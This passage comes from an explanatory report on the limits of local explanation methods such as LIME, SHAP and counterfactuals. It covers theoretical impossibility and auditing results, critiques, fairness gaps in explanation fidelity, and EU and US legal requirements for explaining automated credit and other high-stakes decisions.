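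|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all smooth functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all smooth functions |

The nearest counterfactual does so well because it guarantees that every closer input gets the same label as the original. But practical software usually finds a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP values are uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, even though they recover each feature's contribution exactly. Knowing exactly how much income contributes at one value may give no information about its contribution at a slightly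 higher value.

The results for anchors show a weakness in the definition of informativeness. An applicant who satisfies a rule with 99 percent precision has good reason to expect the usual decision, yet the rule counts as uninformative for deep trees. This is because Rademacher complexity is calculated by choosing the best-fitting function after drawing the random inputs, so a deep enough tree can always have its 1 percent of exceptions where those inputs fall. A claim about what usually happens can therefore be useful without being informative in this sense, although Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition for useful explanations.

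Random sampling can bound how often a surrogate agrees with any model f in a neighborhood, whether or not f is smooth. Suppose the surrogate's label matches f's on 950 of 1,000 fresh random perturbations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the agreement rate over the whole neighborhood is between 90.7 and 99.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is an average rate, so it does not guarantee that the surrogate matches f on any particular neighbor.

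Günther and colleagues also answer the objection that an explanation should account for a single decision, not reveal the whole function. They reply that local methods compute their explanations by probing f at other inputs, so the explanations necessarily constrain f there to some extent. They also doubt that anyone can formally judge an explanation's quality in complete isolation from other explanations. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, instead judge an explanation by its value to a decision-maker with a stated task, a standard by which a 99 percent rule could be very valuable.

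### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, start from tasks such as describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it should not rely on, and advising people on how to change a decision. They consider methods that are complete, meaning that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. SHAP has both properties. They prove that for moderately rich sets of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring the model's behavior.

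A model with one feature shows how completeness can cause this. The feature's contribution must equal f(x) minus the baseline, whatever f does around x. If an applicant's score is 0.2 above average, income gets a contribution of +0.2, whether a small raise would increase the score or lower it. Querying the model once more, at a slightly higher income, would show which. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that once the task is clear, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

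This theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME's weights and constant need not add up to f's prediction, but LIME has related problems. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find that LIME and local Shapley values have fundamental limits in detecting locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent.

### Are trained models simple enough?

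The negative results allow f to be any function in a very large set. A natural reply is that training does not produce arbitrary functions, so the recipient should start with a smaller F. If trained models have limited curvature, their gradients are informative.

Some evidence supports this. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, including the redesigned networks of Srinivas and colleagues described earlier. AIhub's *a learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) describes research connecting how well a model can be approximated locally to how well it generalizes to new data. However, a model that performs well across a dataset can still be highly curved near one person.

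The curvature that Srinivas and colleagues measured also shows the limits of this reply. If curvature is at most c times the size of the gradient, a step in the gradient's direction is sure to raise the output only if the step is shorter than 2/c. The average ratios they measured were 271 for the standard network and 25 for the flattest one. If these held throughout the neighborhood, the steps could be at most 0.007 and 0.08 in the network's input units. Low curvature is possible, but ordinary training did not produce it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that explanations of language models computed after training can succeed in principle, but that standard training optimizes for prediction and does not guarantee the conditions they need.

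Many models of tabular data are not smooth. Random forests and boosted trees jump at every split, so no limit on curvature applies to them. Limiting the trees' depth makes SHAP values informative, but the proof for a single tree of depth K uses at least 2ᴷ random inputs, which is 8 for depth 3 and about a million for depth 20.

Even if most trained models were simple, an applicant could not tell whether a particular lender's model was. The 2026 paper on explanation cards illustrates this with a random forest that approves one counterfactual but rejects people who go slightly further in the recommended direction. The reply is therefore much more useful to someone who can measure or restrict the model's complexity than to someone who has only the explanation.

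### Auditing explanations from decisions alone

So far, the explanation has been correct, but a company might supply convenient explanations that do not match its model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations given to many people.

They define a local explanation at x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region that contains x, and gₓ is a simple classifier that is supposed to match f inside it. For instance, the region might contain all applicants with no defaults and incomes between $40,000 and $50,000, and the classifier might approve everyone in it. Four quantities describe such explanations:

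- The local loss is the share of real applicants in the region for whom gₓ and f disagree. If the lender rejects 8 percent of the applicants in this region, the local loss is 0.08.
- The explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- The local mass is the share of all applicants who fall inside the region.
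- The locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

A small local loss is not enough to make an explanation good. If the region contains only x, the loss is zero, but the explanation only repeats the model's decision at x.

The auditor receives n randomly chosen applicants, with their decisions and explanations, and cannot query f on anyone else. The auditor aims to estimate the explainability loss within two tolerances. The tolerance ε₁ allows for explanations whose local loss is close to γ, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final share.

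#### The lower bound

To judge an explanation, the auditor needs to see several applicants from its region. One might hope to get by with a single applicant from each region and combine the evidence across regions, but two lenders show why this fails. Both give everyone in a region the same explanation:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between explanation and decisions | 80% in every region | 100% in half the regions, 60% in the others |
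| Explainability loss at γ = 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One applicant per region: explanation correct | 80% | 80% |
| Two applicants per region: both correct | 64% | 68% |

If the auditor sees only one applicant per region, the lenders look identical, even though half of lender B's explanations are unacceptable. The auditor can tell them apart only by seeing pairs from the same region.

Two applicants from the same region turn up fairly soon, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With a billion equally large regions, the auditor sees the first such pair after about 40,000 applicants on average. The proof therefore uses models that look identical until the auditor has seen m applicants from one region, where m grows as the tolerances shrink. It takes roughly 1/λ^(1−1/m) applicants to get m from the same region, and this number approaches 1/λ for large m.

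Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there are a classifier and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3, whenever

n ≤ c₀ / (ε·λ^(1−c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The result requires tolerances below 1/48, γ below 1/3, and λ small compared with the tolerances. Roughly speaking, the data must also vary continuously in at least one feature. The explanations can be as simple as boxes in which everyone is supposed to get the same decision.

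#### The upper bound

Auditing becomes possible when the regions are large. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg split the applicants into two groups and use the second group to test the explanations given to the first. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of applicants needed is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Suppose every region contains at least 10 percent of all applicants, γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, and ε₂ is 0.05. The formula gives about 100,000 applicants. If the smallest region contains 1 percent of applicants, the formula gives about a million.

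The two bounds are far apart for small regions. With a locality of one in a billion and tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proof rule out reliable auditing only up to roughly 70,000 applicants, while the upper bound with γ = 0.1 is about 10¹⁵. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, so both imply that auditing takes more applicants as the regions shrink.

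The upper bound is also loose when only a few regions are tiny, because λ depends on the smallest one. If fewer than 1 percent of applicants had such regions, ignoring those applicants would change the explainability loss by less than 0.01.

### How small the regions become

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which accurate linear explanations need extremely small regions. The data lie on three closely spaced, nested spheres. The classifier returns −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. A large ball around a point on the outer sphere reaches all three spheres, and no flat boundary can separate the middle one from both of the others. A small ball avoids this problem but contains hardly any data, because the share of a sphere within a short distance r of a point shrinks roughly in proportion to r^(d−1), where d is the number of features.

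They prove that any linear explanation at such a point has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d). The table compares this limit on mass with the share of applicants who fall in the same quartile on every feature, which is the region implied by LIME's default bins. The table assumes that the features are independent, so this share is 1/4ᵈ.

| Features | Limit for the three spheres | Same quartile on every feature |
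|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

With 20 features, a lender could serve everyone on Earth and still expect most applicants to have no one else in their region.

Features in real data are often correlated, which makes the data less sparse than this. If ten features always rose and fell together, only four combinations of quartiles would occur, and a quarter of all applicants would share each one. The spheres are also a constructed worst case, and for images Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from published examples rather than measured regions. They believe an explanation of an image is so specific to that picture that the classifier it implies would fail on almost any other natural image.

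Applying the framework to LIME also takes some interpretation, because LIME reports weights but no region. Its default kernel is wide, so the region might contain much of the data. Auditing would then be feasible but would probably reveal a large local loss. Shapley values do not fit the framework at all, because they come with neither a region nor a local classifier.

### An auditor who can query the model

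The lower bound applies only when the auditor must wait for real applicants to fall inside a region. An auditor who can query f can instead create 1,000 inputs inside a given region and compare f's labels with those of the region's classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured disagreement is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95 percent confidence, whether there are two features or 2,000. Repeating this for 1,000 applicants takes a million queries, which is a lot but does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

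This workaround requires the provider to disclose the region and the surrogate, not just a list of weights, and to answer the queries with the same model that makes the real decisions. The auditor also measures something other than the local loss, which counts disagreements among real applicants. Created inputs may include combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A surrogate could fail on those and work well for real people, or the reverse. Drawing realistic inputs from a tiny region requires a good model of the population, which the auditor may not have.

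Full access to the model allows stronger checks. In a decision tree, an auditor can list every leaf that overlaps the region and find all the inputs for which the explanation is wrong, including exceptions too rare for sampling to catch. In a neural network, the auditor can try to certify a measured slope by bounding the curvature over the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard greater access as the only way to make progress, but they do not prove how much is enough. They also stress that a low explainability loss is only a first requirement, because a provider could choose explanations that closely match the model's decisions but still mislead people in other ways.

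## Surrogate explanations in audits of high-stakes decisions

Auditors of models that inform bail, lending or medical decisions often start from explanations that the model's provider supplies. Rudin argues that institutions should not rely on explained black boxes for such decisions and should use models that people can read directly. The central argument has four steps:

1. A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box. People could then use the surrogate alone, and the black box would be unnecessary.
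2. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs.
3. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Someone who cannot tell which ones cannot trust any of them.
4. Someone who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the black box either.

### How far the argument holds

A readable surrogate that matched the model on every input would make the model unnecessary, but a local surrogate covers only the neighborhood of one input. A linear surrogate can match a ReLU network's logit exactly near most inputs, yet a lender still needs the network to score the next applicant.

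An imperfect surrogate is wrong somewhere, but in the argument, an error of 0.001 in a probability counts the same as one that reverses a decision.

Whether a 10 percent error rate discredits every explanation depends on who can find the errors. An auditor with access to the original model and its surrogate can run both on 1,000 cases and list the 100 where they disagree. Checking the weights takes more queries, because a surrogate can match a prediction and still have the wrong weights. A defendant who receives only a printed list of weights can't check the predictions or the weights, so Rudin's conclusion that none of the explanations can be trusted holds for the defendant.

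The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a black box can't be trusted because its explanations can't be. A poor explanation removes one reason to trust the model, but it is not evidence that the model is inaccurate. A court can check the accuracy of rearrest scores without any explanation by comparing them with later arrests.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features, as in Rudin's example of a surrogate that wrongly uses race. Suppose a model's only input is the number of past arrests, and it flags defendants with three or more. If 90 of 100 defendants in one racial group have that many arrests and 10 of 100 in another do, the rule "flag everyone in the first group" agrees with the model on 180 of the 200 defendants, even though it uses race instead of arrests. These numbers exaggerate real correlations, but they show why agreement on real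 cases cannot establish which features a model uses. A list of the model's inputs would reveal the mistake.

An accurate surrogate can also leave out what a judge needs to know. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may be unaware of this. They could not learn it from a list of the top K features, since a feature may be missing either because the model does not use it or because the list is too short. COMPAS also requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff independently mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of questionnaires contain an error, and in those cases even a perfect surrogate would explain a score based on false information.

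### Replies to Rudin

Defenders of approximate explanations accept that a short surrogate cannot match a complex model everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from this that an explanation should at least match the model near the case in question. Hullman, Guo and Ustun would judge an explanation by its value for a stated decision, and by that standard an approximation with known errors can still be useful.

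Rudin argues that people seldom need to settle for an approximation. For tabular data with meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicted recidivism as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and being able to read the results helped the team correct its data.

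This evidence is strong for tabular data and weaker elsewhere. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that some high-stakes application might require a black box, though Rudin had not encountered such an application. An auditor usually has to examine the model the provider deployed, but can still ask how accurate a readable model was on the same data.

### When one group gets worse explanations

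Rudin's 90 percent figure is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on one group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model for 900 of 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 45 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |

The surrogate is wrong for more than half of the applicants in group B. The average does not show this because group B makes up only a tenth of all applicants.

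Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, without the group label, and explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP. Their main score was the share of people for whom the surrogate and the black box fell on the same side of 0.5. These are LIME's gaps in percentage points:

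| Model predicts | People | Groups compared | Average minus worst group, logistic regression | Average minus worst group, neural network | Mean gap between groups, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 (race) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 (sex) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
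| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 (race) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps are large on two datasets and small on the other two. They are also smaller for logistic regression, whose form is closer to the linear surrogate's.

The larger group can receive the worse explanations. With two groups, the gap between the average and the group with worse explanations equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population. For income, these gaps are 6.9 and 20.6, so the group with better explanations is about one third of the population, and the worse explanations went to the larger group, which in this dataset is men. This is probably because the network gives most women a probability of high income far enough below 0.5 that LIME can be inaccurate and still return the right label. Consistent with this, the gap was only 3.0 points when measured by AUROC, which does not depend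 on a threshold.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested surrogates that imitate a whole model. Across 16 combinations of dataset, black box and surrogate, fidelity was lowest for the largest group in seven and for the smallest group in six, so auditors need to check every group.

#### What the scores leave out

The study scored LIME and SHAP only at each person's own data, not on perturbations around it. SHAP's gaps from the model's output were zero when it used every feature, because its weights then add up to that output by design. Limiting the number of features produced gaps for SHAP and widened them for LIME.

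A fidelity score measured only at the input can be misleading. Balagopalan and colleagues varied the spread of LIME's perturbations from 0.001 to 20, and at the widest settings the surrogates matched nearly every prediction. Almost all the perturbations were then too far from the input to carry weight, so the explanations were uninformative in the same way as those from a very narrow kernel.

#### Reading discrimination from a surrogate

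Unequal errors can also distort an audit for discrimination. Let the gap be the average output for group A minus the average output for group B. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in g = gap in f + (average of g − f in group A) − (average of g − f in group B)

Suppose a model approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a gap of 20 points. If the surrogates' outputs average 5 points too low for group A and 5 points too high for group B, their gap is only 10 points. An auditor who has the model's decisions should compute the gap from those instead.

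#### Remedies and consequences

One remedy is to fit LIME's surrogate, find the perturbations it mislabels, and refit it with more weight on them. For the neural networks, this reduced the AUROC gaps on three datasets but not on the recidivism data. Gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. Balancing the groups before fitting a decision tree to the whole model mostly did not help.

To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. When the model is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8 percent of the time with a good explanation and 90 percent with a poor one. When the model is wrong, the officer decides correctly 65 percent of the time with a good explanation and 68 percent with a poor one, because a poor explanation may make the officer doubt the prediction.

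The simulated effect is small. If the model is right for 90 percent of applicants, and one sex always gets good explanations while the other gets them 70 percent of the time, the officer's accuracy differs by about 0.7 percentage points between the sexes. Across 60,000 applicants a year, this difference would mean more than 200 additional wrong decisions. The figures for good explanations come from a study of beer reviews and those for poor explanations are assumed, so the simulation illustrates how harm could arise but does not measure it.

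Equal fidelity across groups would not make explanations equally useful to everyone. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also ask whether all groups can understand and act on the explanations they receive. They argue that an auditor cannot establish from observational data whether explanations are fair without adding causal assumptions.

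### Whether explanations help people find faults

LIME's husky–wolf study, described earlier, is evidence that explanations can expose a bad model, because most of the students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it after seeing them. But nearly half of all the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, so many already had the right suspicion.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a false clue when they do not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a false clue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

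To confirm that a model relied on the clue, the researchers added the clue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85 percent of those images to the clue's class. A normal model had to stay below 10 percent for every clue and class.

The researchers tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map, a method that measures reliance on user-defined concepts, and a ranking of the most influential training images. They did not test LIME. When they knew what the clue was, the heat maps and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. When they examined only images without the clue, no method could conclusively identify a faulty model. The heat maps also raised false alarms about models that did not use the clue.

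In a separate study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier. None of the explanations helped them detect the fault unless they were warned about possible false clues. Even then, only the concept method helped, and only when the clues were visible.

LIME has the same limitation for images that lack the clue. It masks parts of an image but never adds a hospital tag, so the explanation of an untagged X-ray cannot show that a tag would change the label. Background blur, like the sepia tint that Ribeiro and colleagues described, is also hard to express as the presence or absence of a patch.

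*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favorably that some explanations may help detect unknown false clues, and it proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. The disagreement is about how much explanations can help auditors search for such clues. Once an auditor suspects a particular clue, adding it to new cases and counting how many labels change is a more direct test than any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm that their models were faulty.

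The form of an explanation also affects which faults people notice. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. Some styles seemed better at exposing unfairness across a whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. Some made people more confident that the algorithm was fair, so a provider's choice of style can influence an audit.

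### When the provider and the recipient want different things

A lender that has rejected an applicant may prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot contest, whereas a developer debugging a model wants to find its faults. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives two reasons why explanations work poorly in cases like the lender's. A model's data describe the world coarsely and incompletely, which limits what any explanation can mention. Even within those data, no single explanation is the correct one, so the provider is free to choose one.

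Earlier examples support the second point. The weight of second class on the Titanic changed sign depending on the order of the features, and the best slope near two decision boundaries depended on the width of the neighborhood. A provider could defend any of these results, and the recipient would not know the others existed. The paper argues that this freedom is enough to produce explanations nobody can contest, even if the provider does not try to exploit a particular method. Researchers have also demonstrated deliberately misleading explanations.

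Auditors and regulators can limit the provider's discretion in explaining a decision by specifying the comparison in advance. For example, they can ask what the score would have been with $5,000 more income and everything else unchanged. That question has one answer for a given model, which a single query can check, whereas "How important was income?" has many defensible answers.

### What the law requires

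#### European Union

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes the court's judgment of February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. Under EU data protection law, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

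The court added that it could be appropriate to tell customers how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The press release mentions neither surrogates nor a minimum fidelity, but the words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with a surrogate whose fidelity nobody has checked.

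Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

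The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its main rules on these high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to December 2, 2027. The affected uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without them it is unclear which decisions the right covers. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems in use before the postponed date unless their design later changes significantly. A rejected applicant therefore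 cannot yet count on Article 86, but the data protection ruling does not depend on the AI Act's timetable.

#### United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to complex models in *Circular 2022-03* (2022), stating that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. In a note on post-hoc explanations, the CFPB added that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

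The CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on the reasons lenders give for rejections, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give the principal reasons. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents, and that enforcement and private lawsuits continue. A lender that takes its reasons from an inaccurate surrogate still risks giving the wrong ones, although the CFPB's explicit statement about validation has been withdrawn.

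### What an auditor should ask for

Since none of these rules sets a minimum fidelity, auditors have to request the evidence themselves. Four requests address the problems described above.

1. Fidelity for each case. The provider should report the error at the input, and R² and RMSE on fresh perturbations. It should also state which scores are too low for it to issue an explanation.
2. Fidelity for each group, with the number of people in it. An agreement rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 people and 2.5 with 1,000. The auditor should look at the lowest group score as well as the gap, because a provider can close a gap by making everyone's explanations worse.
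3. The neighborhood. This includes the distribution of perturbations, the kernel width, the values that replace removed features, and the limit on the number of features. Results for a narrower and a wider neighborhood show whether any weight changes sign.
4. Direct queries to the model that made the decisions. With these, the auditor can test the stated reasons, add suspected false clues, and check whether the provider's advice would change the outcome.

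Querying the model can reveal errors that fidelity scores miss. Suppose an applicant scores 0.42, the lender approves loans at 0.50, and the surrogate gives a recent default a weight of −0.30. The applicant would expect a score of 0.72 without the default. If a query with the default removed returns 0.45, clearing the default would not be enough to get the loan. Perhaps a short job history is enough for rejection by itself. Two more queries, one with a longer job history and one with both changes, would show whether the two features interact.

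Querying the model also requires far fewer cases than waiting for real applicants, but a provider may object that the queries would reveal trade secrets. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling limits this objection in the European Union by requiring a company that invokes trade secrets to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.
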